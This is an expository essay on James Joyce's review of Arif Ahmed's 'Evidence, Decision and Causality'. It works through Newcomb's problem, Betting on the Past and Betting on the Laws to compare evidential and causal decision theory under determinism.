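# James Joyce's review of Arif Ahmed's Evidence, Decision and Causality

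## The book, the review and the two theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of your acts are uncertain. In its standard form, you list the outcomes an act might have, multiply the value of each by its probability, add up the products and choose an act with the highest total. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probability to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you weight each outcome by its probability given the act, which amounts to choosing the act that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, since an act is usually good news because of what it causes.

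Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) defends EDT. James M. Joyce reviewed it in the April 2016 issue of *The Journal of Philosophy* (volume 113, pages 224–232). Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, was already a party to the dispute. His own *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) argues that any adequate account of rational choice must take account of the chooser's beliefs about what causes what. Its main technical result is a theorem on which CDT and the best-known form of EDT, due to Richard Jeffrey, are both instances of a more general theory.

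Ahmed, then a senior lecturer at Cambridge, takes the opposite view. He begins the preface by calling causality "a pointless superstition", though he then concentrates on the charge that it is pointless. He grants that causal relations exist but denies that beliefs about them have any special role in decision. His argument that causality doesn't matter in this way consists largely, in the preface's words, of "schemes for extracting money from the people who think it does".

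This account of the review's arguments relies entirely on reports by two philosophers, not on Joyce's own text. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out Joyce's answer to a version of Betting on the Past, Ahmed's case of a bet on whether the past determined that you would perform a certain act. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, describes more briefly Joyce's treatment of Betting on the Laws, in which you affirm or deny a law of nature that you are confident is true. Neither philosopher is neutral, since Kment thinks Joyce's verdict is wrong and Schwarz, though he sides with causal decision theory, prefers a different solution. Neither report covers Joyce's judgement of the book as a whole.

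### Two ways of supposing an act

Both theories start from credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Both also fit a single template, which Kment writes as follows:

U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) × V(O)

Here U(A) is the choiceworthiness of act A, V(O) is the value of outcome O, and the sum is over all outcomes. Cr_A(O) is your credence in O on the supposition that you do A. The dispute is about what "supposition" means.

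For EDT, to suppose an act is to imagine learning that you will perform it. Cr_A(O) is then the ordinary conditional probability Cr(O | A), your credence in O and A together divided by your credence in A:

EDT: U(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O)

For CDT, to suppose an act is to ask what would happen if you performed it. In the simplest version, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper put forward in 1978, Cr_A(O) is your credence in a conditional, "if I were to do A, O would result". With an arrow for that conditional, the formula is:

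CDT: U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

The two kinds of supposition can easily give different results. News that a neighbour has called the doctor raises your credence that someone in the house is ill, but nobody there would be healthier if the neighbour had not called. On the usual reading of such conditionals, which goes back to David Lewis, you keep the past almost exactly as it was, change the act, and see what follows.

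Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that each act would lead to one particular outcome, which can be false when chance is involved. Lewis and Joyce each built versions of CDT that don't need this assumption. Kment points out that their versions agree with Gibbard and Harper's simpler formula wherever the assumption holds, as it does in the cases that matter here, so the simpler formula is enough.

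Ahmed considers it an advantage of EDT that its formula needs no causal information, whereas Lewis's version of CDT, which the book adopts, needs very detailed hypotheses about the chance of each outcome given each act. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, is only partly persuaded. Ahmed's book starts from a preference relation that ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news, which is bound to make EDT look neat. Joyce's 1999 book starts from one that ranks them by how good it would be if they were true, which makes CDT look neat and leaves EDT needing extra work. Schwarz calls this part of the comparison a tie but allows that EDT is conceptually simpler, though simplicity would count for little if EDT gave bad advice.

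### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, was the first case to divide the two theories. You have a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box in front of you, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast yesterday that you would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that you would take both. You know all this, and you know that your choice has no effect on the forecast. You are also 99% confident that the forecast is right, whichever choice you make.

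| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let value equal money. Given that you take one box, your credence that the million is there is 0.99; given that you take both, it is 0.01. EDT therefore yields:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

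EDT recommends one box by a wide margin. With these prizes, and a predictor equally reliable about either choice, it would still recommend one box at any reliability above 50.05%.

CDT uses a single credence for both rows. The contents of the box do not depend on what you do now, so if the million is there, it would be there whichever choice you made. Call your credence that it is there p:

One box: p × 1,000,000

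Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever p is, so the difference is the same whether you are almost certain that the opaque box is empty or that it is full.

That constant lead reflects a dominance argument, which needs no probabilities. One act dominates another when it does better in every state that the choice cannot influence. Here the opaque box either contains the million or is empty, and in either state taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one. If you should never choose a dominated act, you should take both. Kment also presents a related argument from Nozick. If you could see into the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw. You already know this, so it seems perverse to choose differently merely because you are less informed.

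An evidentialist can accept the premise of Nozick's argument and resist the conclusion. Your choice is very strong evidence about the contents until you see them. After that it is no longer evidence about them, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The dispute is over whether advice that suits someone who has seen the contents also suits someone who hasn't.

The dominance argument meets a similar obstacle. Everybody agrees that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. A student might reason that, whether she passes or fails her exam, she would rather not have spent the week revising, and so she should not revise. This reasoning is bad, and the fault can be explained either by the fact that revising helps to cause a pass or by the fact that it is evidence of one. Paul Weirich, in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2015), explains that each camp bases its restriction on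 one of these explanations. Causalists allow dominance reasoning when the states are causally independent of the acts, whereas Ahmed allows it only when they are evidentially independent. Both restrictions block the student's argument. In Newcomb's problem, the causal restriction permits the dominance argument but the evidential one does not, so, as Weirich says, the appeal to dominance does not decide the matter.

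Evidentialists often argue, and Ahmed agrees, that taking one box is rational because people who do so end up, on average, far richer than people who take both. Causalists usually answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. On their view, the two-boxer found one box empty and got as much as he could, while the one-boxer passed up an available $1,000. They concede that someone who saw the problem coming might rationally turn himself into a one-boxer before the prediction, if he could, but deny that this makes the later choice of one box rational. I do not think either side can be argued out of its position from Newcomb's problem alone, since each reply restates a standard of success that the other side rejects.

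### How the book argues

Because opinion on Newcomb's problem is so divided, Ahmed looks for other cases. In Chapter 4 he defends EDT by examining the real-life situations in which it is supposed to give plainly bad advice, and he rejects most of them. In later chapters he argues against CDT with cases in which it is supposed to go wrong: bets in a deterministic world, bets on measurements in quantum mechanics, and sequences of choices.

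The most famous of the supposed real-life cases concerns smoking. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, and the two go together only because a certain gene causes both. You would slightly prefer to smoke, but you badly want not to have cancer. Smoking looks like evidence of the gene, so EDT seems to imply that you should abstain, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. Ahmed answers with the tickle defence. The gene presumably causes smoking by causing an urge to smoke, and you can tell whether you have the urge. Once you know that, smoking gives you no further evidence of the gene, so EDT implies that you should smoke, just as CDT does.

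Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, doubts that rational people must know their own desires so well. Suppose you believe that the gene produces an irresistible desire to smoke, and you lack the gene without knowing it. Abstaining would then be excellent news, and EDT would recommend it. Schwarz is not entirely sure that this case is coherent. But if it is, it counts against EDT whether or not anyone is ever in it, so a defence that covers only realistic cases does not answer it.

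Ahmed does accept one family of Newcomb problems as realistic, namely versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma. Two people who think alike must each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and whatever one does, the other does better by defecting. Each person's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too, so EDT can recommend cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. Schwarz comments that neither answer is obviously wrong, so the case gives neither side a strong argument against the other.

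Before turning to determinism, the book also discusses a case from Andy Egan (2007). You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without them and are confident that you are not one, but only a psychopath would press the button. CDT ranks pressing above doing nothing, yet pressing looks suicidal. Weirich describes a causal reply, based on a 2012 paper by Joyce, that separates the rule for evaluating acts from the rule for choosing among them and lets the rule for choosing take account of the evidence an act would provide about its own effects.

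Ahmed argues that this reply would make CDT's preferences circular. He imagines a second button that does the same thing as the original but leaves you slightly worse off, and pressing it is no evidence that you are a psychopath. CDT ranks the second button above doing nothing, and the original button above the second. If it also ranks doing nothing above the original button, the rankings form a circle. Weirich answers that changing the available options can change the grounds for preferring one to another, so preferences drawn from three different choices need not fit into a single order. This avoids the circle, but the causalist must give up a simple ranking of acts that holds from one choice to the next.

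Weirich nevertheless calls the book "a very welcome addition to the literature", praises the ingenuity of its new arguments and recommends it to all decision theorists. He also replies to several of those arguments on behalf of causal decision theory.

Ahmed's cases against CDT offer two kinds of evidence. In some, CDT recommends an act in a single choice, and the reader is meant to see that the act is foolish. Betting on the Past and Betting on the Laws are cases of this kind, and their strength depends on whether the reader agrees. Schwarz shares Ahmed's judgement about Betting on the Laws but is inclined to disagree with him about Betting on the Past.

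In other cases, a follower of CDT makes a series of choices, takes the recommended act at each step, and ends up worse off than another available series would have left him, whatever the state of the world. The main example is Newcomb Insurance, in which you face a Newcomb problem and then bet on whether the prediction was right. This objection rests on arithmetic rather than on the intuitions used in the single-choice cases, but it counts against CDT only if a theory of choice should be judged on a whole series of acts as well as on each act in it. The replies that Kment and Schwarz report from Joyce's review concern single choices in a deterministic world.

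## Betting on the Past and Joyce's reply

CDT's instruction to hold fixed whatever your act cannot influence is hard to follow in a deterministic world. A deterministic law, L, together with the complete state of the world at one time, fixes everything that happens at all times. You can influence neither L nor the distant past, yet together they entail what you will do now. Schwarz points out in the blog post *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) that you therefore cannot hold both fixed and still compare different choices. Lewis's reading of the conditionals keeps the past almost intact and lets you act differently through a small violation of the actual laws, which Lewis called a miracle.

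Betting on the Past turns this into a bet. You are confident that L is true. P is a proposition about the state of the world long ago. P and L together entail that you will now lower your hand, while L and the falsity of P entail that you will raise it. You must do one or the other, with these payoffs:

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower your hand | $1 | −$10 |

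As in Newcomb's problem, CDT uses a single credence for both rows, here your credence p that P is true:

Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising leads by 9 at any value of p, so the advice also can't change with anything you learn about your own act by noticing which way you are leaning. The causal theorist's reply to Egan's psychopath button relied on such evidence, so it doesn't help here.

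Now suppose you are certain of L. If you raise your hand, P is false and you lose $1. If you lower it, P is true and you win $1. So EDT values raising at −1 and lowering at 1. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), one of the articles this part of the book draws on, Ahmed says that CDT here recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and he concludes that the theory "stands refuted".

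Kment agrees that lowering is the only rational choice, but his explanation does not depend on the sums. He compares raising your hand to betting that you are not taking that very bet, which undermines itself, and lowering it to betting that you are taking that very bet.

Some causalists also agree about the case. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) defend a modified form of CDT that recommends lowering. They describe a starker bet, in which Simone is certain of determinism and 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws together entail that she will not bet. On the standard causal calculation, betting is worth $9,899.90 and refusing is worth $0, but if Simone bets, she can only lose $10.

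A causalist has some flexibility in Simone's case, because her confidence in H should fall as she leans towards betting, which lowers the causal value of betting. There is no such flexibility with Ahmed's payoffs, because the lead of 9 is the same whatever the agent believes.

### Is it Newcomb's problem again?

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, is inclined to raise his hand. He restates the case without a bet. You strongly want P to be true, and you also like raising your hand. P is in effect a prediction that you will lower it. It would be good news if that prediction had been made, but you have no control over that, only over whether you do something you enjoy. Causalists reason the same way when they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz adds that nothing good would happen *as a result* of lowering your hand, so it is hard to see why that would be better. He admits that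 he has no strong intuition about the case, and he is tempted by the view that there is no fact about what you should do in it.

The parallel is weaker if you are certain of L. In the usual Newcomb problem, the predictor is sometimes wrong, so a two-boxer might leave with $1,001,000, but nobody who is right to be certain of L can raise a hand and collect $10. Sandgren and Williamson base their argument on this difference. They accept that it may be true that you would win $10 if you raised your hand, but they argue that you could win that way only by breaking a law of nature, and that acting in the hope of doing so is wishful thinking.

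When you are very confident of L but not certain, the difference becomes one of degree. Sandgren and Williamson consider a version in which you are 99% confident that the state of P determines your act. They decline to say what you should do, partly because they have no firm intuition about it. This matters for Joyce because the version he discusses, as Kment reports it, allows L to be false.

### What exactly is the bet?

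Schwarz also suspects that some of the appeal of lowering comes from the way Ahmed introduces the case. Ahmed first describes P as the proposition that the past is such as to cause you to take the second bet, the one you accept by lowering your hand. He uses the same wording in his paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*. On that wording, P arguably means little more than that you will lower your hand, and not by chance. You could then make P false just by raising your hand. CDT would therefore recommend lowering your hand, as Ahmed does, and the case would no longer be a counterexample.

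Ahmed makes this wording more precise, but does so differently in the book and the article. In the book, P is the proposition that the past state together with a *named* system of laws entails that you lower your hand. The article refers instead to the true laws of the actual world, whatever they are. Schwarz objects to the article's version with an example. Suppose you can bet on or against the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. This looks like a logical truth, so you plan to bet on it. But if you had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems you would have won, and CDT appears to advise betting against a logical truth.

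Schwarz thinks the sentence has two meanings. On the first, it is trivially true in whatever world you are in. The second describes one particular world in complete detail, and nobody without perfect information should bet on that. The paradox comes from using the first meaning to judge the bet and the second to work out what would have happened. He thinks the article's version of P makes it easy to switch meanings in the same way.

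In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) draw a different lesson from a similar bet. The bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. Under standard CDT, you should bet if you think you are unlikely to, and they count this as a real counterexample to the theory.

Somebody also has to find out whether P is true to settle the bet, and Ahmed suggests that the person offering the bets could infer this from watching what you do. Schwarz replies that your winnings would then depend on your act and not on the past, so CDT would again tell you to lower your hand. Ahmed recognises the problem and proposes that the agent could instead just care whether P is true, with no bet to settle. Schwarz accepts that CDT might recommend raising in that version, but objects that readers who formed their judgement on the earlier versions may carry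 it over to this one, where it has less support.

These points weaken the appeal to what is obvious, but the lead of 9 remains if P is purely about the past, L is a separately named law, and you care about P for its own sake. Joyce's argument addresses a version that separates P and L in this way, so it doesn't depend on a trick of wording.

### Joyce's argument

Kment reports the argument in a few lines. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

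1. If L is true, the past and the laws leave only one act possible.
2. If only one act is possible, you are not really facing a choice.
3. Deliberation should therefore evaluate the acts only on the assumption that L is false.
4. If L is false, the past and the laws are compatible with both acts.
5. On that assumption, raising your hand has the higher expected value, so you should raise it.

It helps to split the payoff table according to whether L is true:

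| | L true, P true | L true, P false | L false, P true | L false, P false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | impossible | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower | $1 | impossible | $1 | −$10 |

Suppose that your credence in L is 0.99 and that your credence in P, if L is false, is 0.5. Suppose also that neither figure depends on which act you perform. Joyce's argument discards the two columns in which L is true, which leaves:

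Raise: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5

Lower: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

EDT keeps all four columns, but for each act it counts only the outcomes that are possible given that act. With L true, raising always loses $1 and lowering always wins $1:

Raise: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 4.5 = −0.945

Lower: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4.5) = 0.945

The two theories disagree even though neither gives any weight to an impossible outcome. Unlike Joyce's argument, the ordinary causal calculation does give such outcomes weight, in effect filling the impossible cells with a gain of $10 for raising and a loss of $10 for lowering. Joyce's case for raising rests entirely on your 1% credence that L is false. If you follow his advice here, you have a 99.5% chance of losing $1.

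Sandgren and Williamson quote two passages from the review that bear on what justifies ignoring the other 99%. Joyce writes that if Alice, the agent in the example, is in a deterministic case, then "whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise", and so she could not have done better. Such cases are "a wash" when the question is what she should do. This answers the charge that CDT leads her into a certain loss. If L is true and Alice raises her hand, she loses $1, but winning $1 was never open to her. By the same reasoning, if she lowers her hand under L, she wins $1 but deserves no credit for it.

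Sandgren and Williamson read Joyce as saying that Betting on the Past is not a decision at all, so decision theory has no advice to give. Kment reads him as recommending that you raise your hand. The two readings can be reconciled if the first is about someone certain of determinism and the second is about someone who has some doubt. If the deterministic states count neither for nor against either act, the doubter's choice depends only on their remaining credence. Schwarz's brief report fits this, since he says that Joyce also ends up defending a verdict in Betting on the Laws.

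The idea has a precedent in Sobel (1988), who argued that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open. Jeffrey had argued that people in Newcomb problems cannot see themselves as making free choices. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) replied that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to EDT. This is consistent with his later view of Betting on the Past, because a fallible forecast leaves both acts possible, whereas P and L together rule one out.

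Without qualification, step 2 would imply that nobody in a deterministic world ever makes a choice. Joyce avoids this by making whether an agent faces a choice depend on how she frames the problem. In the second passage that Sandgren and Williamson quote, he says that someone who uses states that each entail a single act is "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". She is trying to find out what she will do, not deciding what to do. Somebody wondering whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", neither of which entails what she will do, so she faces a real decision even if determinism is true. On Sandgren and Williamson's reading, the agent in Betting on the Past cannot reframe her problem in this way, because the payoffs depend on a deterministic hypothesis.

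### Does the argument work?

Kment doubts step 2. The past and the laws might determine your act by determining that you genuinely decide to perform it. Sandgren and Williamson make a similar objection to the role Joyce gives to framing. People who think determinism is compatible with choice don't normally accept the excuse that the universe made the choice and the person merely found out. Sandgren and Williamson ask why that excuse should become acceptable just because the person cares whether a deterministic hypothesis is true. Although it is already determined which act you will perform, you don't know which one it is, and it seems that you can treat both as open while you decide.

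Kment also finds it unclear how to extend the argument to someone who is certain of L, since such a person has no credence in the case where L is false. Perhaps there is then no point in deliberating, but this produces an odd jump. Joyce's values stay at 4.5 and −4.5 however close your credence in L gets to 1, but at 1 there are no values. EDT's advice also changes, but at an intermediate point. With the figures above, it recommends raising when your credence in L is below 9/11, or about 0.82, and lowering when it is higher.

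His last objection is a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism true | Determinism false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

You are very confident of determinism, and your confidence is the same whichever bet you take. If deliberation must assume that determinism is false, you should bet against it, because on that assumption you would win $1 instead of nothing. You would be giving up a very probable $1,000,000, and accepting a very probable loss of the same size, to gain $1 in a case you think unlikely. Kment thinks this is wrong, and it is hard to disagree. Unlike in Betting on the Past, neither act is evidence about whether determinism is true, which settles the payoffs, so a causalist cannot explain that judgement away as a preference for good news.

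Joyce's remarks about framing suggest a way out. The statement that determinism is true does not by itself entail which bet you will take. If the states were "determinism" and "indeterminism", you would face a real decision, and it would be sensible to bet on determinism. But the same reframing works in Betting on the Past when P concerns only the past. P does not entail that you will lower your hand unless you add L, and the payoffs depend on P alone. If the states are "P" and "not P", you again face a real decision, and by the ordinary causal calculation you should raise your hand. Joyce would still get the verdict he wants, but he would no longer have a reason to set aside the possibility that L is true, and he would lose his answer to the complaint that raising is almost certain to lose.

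Sandgren and Williamson add a case that falls between Joyce's two categories. You have three acts, and each of three states rules out exactly one of them:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Act A can pay 100 only in the state that makes A impossible, so anyone who chooses it gets nothing. Acts B and C each guarantee 10. Every state leaves two acts open, so you seem to face a real choice whichever state is actual, and there is no state for Joyce's argument to discard. But if you give each state a credence of one third, the ordinary causal calculation gives A a value of 33.3 and B and C a value of 6.7 each. Letting your credences adjust as you deliberate, as Joyce's own 2012 theory requires, doesn't help. Sandgren and Williamson work through one version and find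 that you would settle on a credence of 17/19 that you will choose A. This case seems to me more damaging than Betting on the Past, because a causalist who is content to raise a hand there still has to explain what is wrong with choosing A here.

One could also deny that Betting on the Past is a genuine decision by appealing to act-state independence, the requirement that the state used to evaluate an act would be the same whichever act you chose. Williamson and Sandgren liken this reply to Joyce's. It has some force if P includes the claim that L is true, since on Lewis's account L would have been false if you had acted otherwise. But if P is only about the distant past, the reply has no force, because on Lewis's account P would still have had the same truth value.

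### Ahmed's side of the dispute

Ahmed had anticipated part of Joyce's argument. In *Causal Decision Theory is false* he stipulates "soft determinism", on which the agent is free to take either bet even though every past time contained a determining cause of the one she takes. Joyce's second step conflicts with that stipulation. In a passage that Sandgren and Williamson quote from his 2014 article, Ahmed defends it by arguing that decision theory is supposed to apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not those decisions are free in a sense that determinism would exclude. Sandgren and Williamson agree, and give the example of two people who are both certain of determinism but disagree about which state is actual. One is practically certain that she is in a state where a given act loses 100, and the other that she is in a state where it gains 200. Telling both that there is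 nothing to decide would ignore a difference that plainly matters.

This is a good reply to someone who says that decision theory has no application if determinism is true. It is less conclusive against Joyce, because his point about framing is meant to preserve ordinary decisions. He can grant that decision theory applies to taking an umbrella in a deterministic world and still deny that it applies to bets on what the past and the laws make you do. Ahmed needs a reason why these bets are no different, and the objection about the agent who pleads that the universe chose comes closest to providing one.

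Ahmed also considers the complaint that his payoff table is misleading because two of its four outcomes cannot happen if L is true. Sandgren and Williamson report his reply that a causalist cannot ignore such outcomes, because CDT evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent did otherwise, even in worlds that are certainly not actual. They reject this and argue that a causalist may first rule out whatever would break the laws. This dispute does not affect Joyce's argument, because he discards those outcomes along with everything else that happens if L is true.

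Like the causalist, we tend to think of a decision as a fork in a road, with one past behind us and several futures ahead. In the book, Ahmed suggests that we think of it instead as a choice between roads that were always separate. On this view, Alice in Betting on the Past is choosing between a world in which P was always true and one in which it was always false. If that describes her situation fairly, then she has something to decide even under L, and she should lower her hand. A causalist will reply that she can't choose which past to have had.

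Ahmed returned to the subject in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), but no direct reply from him to Joyce's review has come to light.

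## Betting on the Laws and other causal answers

Although Schwarz is inclined to raise his hand in Betting on the Past, he thinks that Betting on the Laws is a real challenge to CDT. You have strong evidence for L, a deterministic law, and your credence in it is just short of 1. You must either affirm L or deny it, and you care only about asserting the truth:

| | L true | L false |
|---|---|---|
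| Affirm L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who has filled a paper with arguments and experiments in favour of L and has only the conclusion left to write. It seems obvious that she should affirm L. If her credence in L is 0.99 whichever act she performs, EDT values affirming L at 0.99 and denying it at 0.01. Ahmed proves that CDT disagrees with EDT here, given Lewis's account of counterfactuals, even though nobody can influence the laws of nature.

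### Ahmed's proof

The proof shows that if you would assert a truth by affirming L, you would also assert a truth by denying it. There are two cases:

1. You affirm L, and L is true. L and the past then determine that you affirm it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same, so something would have broken L. L would therefore have been false, and your denial would have been true.
2. You deny L, but you would have asserted a truth by affirming it. In the closest world where you affirm L, then, L holds and the past is the same as ours. If L also held in our world, the same past and the same law would have made you affirm it here. But you deny it, so L is false and your denial is true.

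Your credence in a proposition can't exceed your credence in something it entails. In this case, the proposition that you would assert a truth by affirming L entails that you would assert a truth by denying L, so you must be at least as confident of the second as of the first. Those two credences are the causal values of the acts, so CDT permits you to deny L, however confident you are of L.

In fact, CDT usually requires it. Assume that if L is false, it would have been false whatever you did. There are then three possibilities:

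| | L true, you affirm it | L true, you deny it | L false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would affirming assert a truth? | Yes | No | No |
| Would denying assert a truth? | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose that your credence in L is 0.99 and that, if L is true, you are equally likely to affirm or deny it. Affirming L is then worth 0.495 and denying it is worth 0.505. The difference equals your credence that L is false, whatever you expect to do. CDT therefore advises you to deny L, even though you are 99% confident that it is true.

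Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't depend on Lewis's account. He thinks any theory worth calling causal must accept a weak dominance principle, which compares worlds that match in every particular fact your choice can't causally influence. If each world where you perform one act is at least as good as every matching world where you perform the other, the principle permits the first act. Matching worlds have the same past, so if you truthfully affirm L in one, L must be false in any matching world where you deny it. Denial therefore does at least as well in every comparison, so the principle permits it.

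### Joyce's answer

Schwarz reports in passing that Joyce defends the counterintuitive verdict that you should deny L. He doesn't give Joyce's reasons, but the argument that Kment reports from the review implies the same verdict. If you must set aside, when deliberating, the states in which the past and the laws leave only one act possible, you must set aside every state in which L is true. In the states that remain, L is false, so denying it scores 1 and affirming it scores 0. This holds at any credence in L below 1, so the scientist's experiments make no difference to what she should write.

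A causalist who thinks that an act may be predetermined has to decide how to treat combinations of act and state that can't occur. The three main options all have drawbacks. You can deliberate as though your act were not predetermined, but this may mean ignoring good evidence. You can remove the impossible combinations and keep the rest, but you may then have to take one box in some Newcomb problems. Or you can keep counting impossible outcomes, as the ordinary causal calculation does in Betting on the Past. Joyce's answer resembles the first option, and its drawback is clearest in Betting on the Laws, where the evidence you ignore is about the very question you are asked.

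His remarks about framing could have led him to the opposite verdict. In Betting on the Past, the agent knows which act each state would rule out if L were true. In Betting on the Laws, the scientist knows that L, if true, rules out one of the acts, but not which one. Neither "L" nor "not L" entails an act, so by the test he applies to ordinary decisions, she is deciding what to write and not merely predicting it. If those are the two states, she should affirm L.

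In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara reports a clarification from Joyce, who sat on his dissertation committee. Joyce thinks that certainty about determinism prevents people from seeing themselves as free only in certain decision problems. This makes his position more moderate, but it also makes it more important to explain why Betting on the Laws should be one of those problems.

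### Letting the past vary

One alternative is to change the account of counterfactuals. Lewis holds the past fixed and lets the laws be broken, whereas Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ from what actually happened.

On Dorr's view, history would have been slightly different all the way back. Lewis worried that such differences would soon grow large. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so over any finite stretch of history, a small enough change in the initial state keeps the world as close as you like to the actual one. Approximate agreement is enough for ordinary claims about the past. If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, that could still have been the first time in months.

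If L would have been true whatever you did, then affirming L would assert a truth exactly when L is true, so you should affirm it. In Betting on the Past, P would have been false if you had raised your hand, so you should lower it. Both verdicts are the ones Ahmed wants, but he objects that a theory based on a non-causal dependence of the past on the present should no longer be called causal. Schwarz partly agrees, though he would still prefer Dorr's version of CDT to EDT.

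A more serious problem is that a similar counterexample can be built about the past instead of the laws. In Williamson and Sandgren's case, Betting on History, you are certain of determinism and very confident that the universe was once in a particular state, and you must affirm or deny that it was. If the past would have been slightly different had you acted otherwise, Ahmed's proof applies again with the past state in place of L, and CDT permits you to deny what you firmly believe.

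In another example from Kment, you bet on whether the laws and yesterday's *actual* state of the universe together entail that you will lower your hand. Dorr's view keeps the laws fixed, and the proposition you bet on refers to the actual past, so its truth doesn't vary with your act. With the same payoffs as in Betting on the Past, CDT recommends raising your hand, which guarantees a loss.

### Keeping both the past and the law

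Williamson and Sandgren want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. Their first proposal uses impossible worlds, which Daniel Nolan had already used to analyse counterfactuals. Suppose L and the past determine that you will affirm L. In the closest world where you deny L, the past is the same and L is still true, so that world is impossible and your denial is false. You therefore assert a truth by affirming L exactly when L is true, and CDT recommends affirming it whenever your credence in L is above one half.

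This proposal needs some way to limit the impossibilities, because otherwise the closest world where you deny L might be one where you also affirm it. Williamson and Sandgren stipulate that, other things being equal, extra impossibilities make a world less similar to ours. In Nolan's example, a world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than one where every proposition is true. Schwarz had proposed a similar idea in *Decision-making under determinism* but was uneasy about assigning values to contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren base the value on which outcomes hold at the impossible world.

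Their second proposal avoids impossible worlds by treating the bet as being about the actual world. A scientist who affirms L presumably means that *this* world obeys it. If she had denied L, a miracle would have occurred in the world she then inhabited, but that has no bearing on the laws of this one. So she should affirm L on this reading too.

You could insist that the bet is about L itself, in whichever world would result from your act. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this bet violates act-state independence, which they sum up as "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". Suppose that L is true and you affirm it. On Lewis's account, you would assert a truth whether you affirmed L or denied it. But if you had denied L, L would have been false, and it might no longer have been true that you would assert a truth by affirming it. Your act can therefore change the state,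 so they conclude that this version is not a genuine decision and that CDT yields no recommendation. They don't think this is much of a problem, because they have no clear intuition about bets on the laws of whichever world would result from your act.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) finds a similar principle in Joyce's review. Joyce objects that states that combine the truth value of L with that of a claim about the past don't satisfy this principle. But Elga notes that Joyce is asking whether these cases are genuine *Newcomb problems*, not whether they are genuine decisions. On this reading, Joyce's main point is that the causal dominance argument doesn't apply to Betting on the Past. He could still recommend an act there on other grounds, as Kment says he does.

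### Ignoring what would break the laws

Neither impossible worlds nor the actual-world reading helps with Betting on the Past. Both keep P fixed and count the impossible $10 for raising your hand, so CDT still recommends raising it. Sandgren and Williamson remove such outcomes with a separate rule. For each act, you set aside the states in which you know that the act would break the laws, adjust your credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and then do the causal calculation. In symbols:

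U(A) = Σ Cr(K | not D_A) × V(A and K)

Here K ranges over the states, and D_A is the proposition that one of the states you are setting aside for act A is true. In Betting on the Past, raising your hand can now only lose and lowering it can only win, so you should lower it. The rule also removes the tempting payoff of 100 in the three-act case that causes trouble for Joyce.

In Betting on the Laws, the rule removes nothing, because you don't know which act L rules out. It therefore has to be combined with one of the other proposals. Williamson and Sandgren illustrate the combination with a version in which a physicist tells you that L, if true, determines that you will not affirm it. You then cannot affirm L truly, so affirming it is worth 0, while denying it is worth your credence that L is false. You should therefore deny L even if you are nearly certain that it is true.

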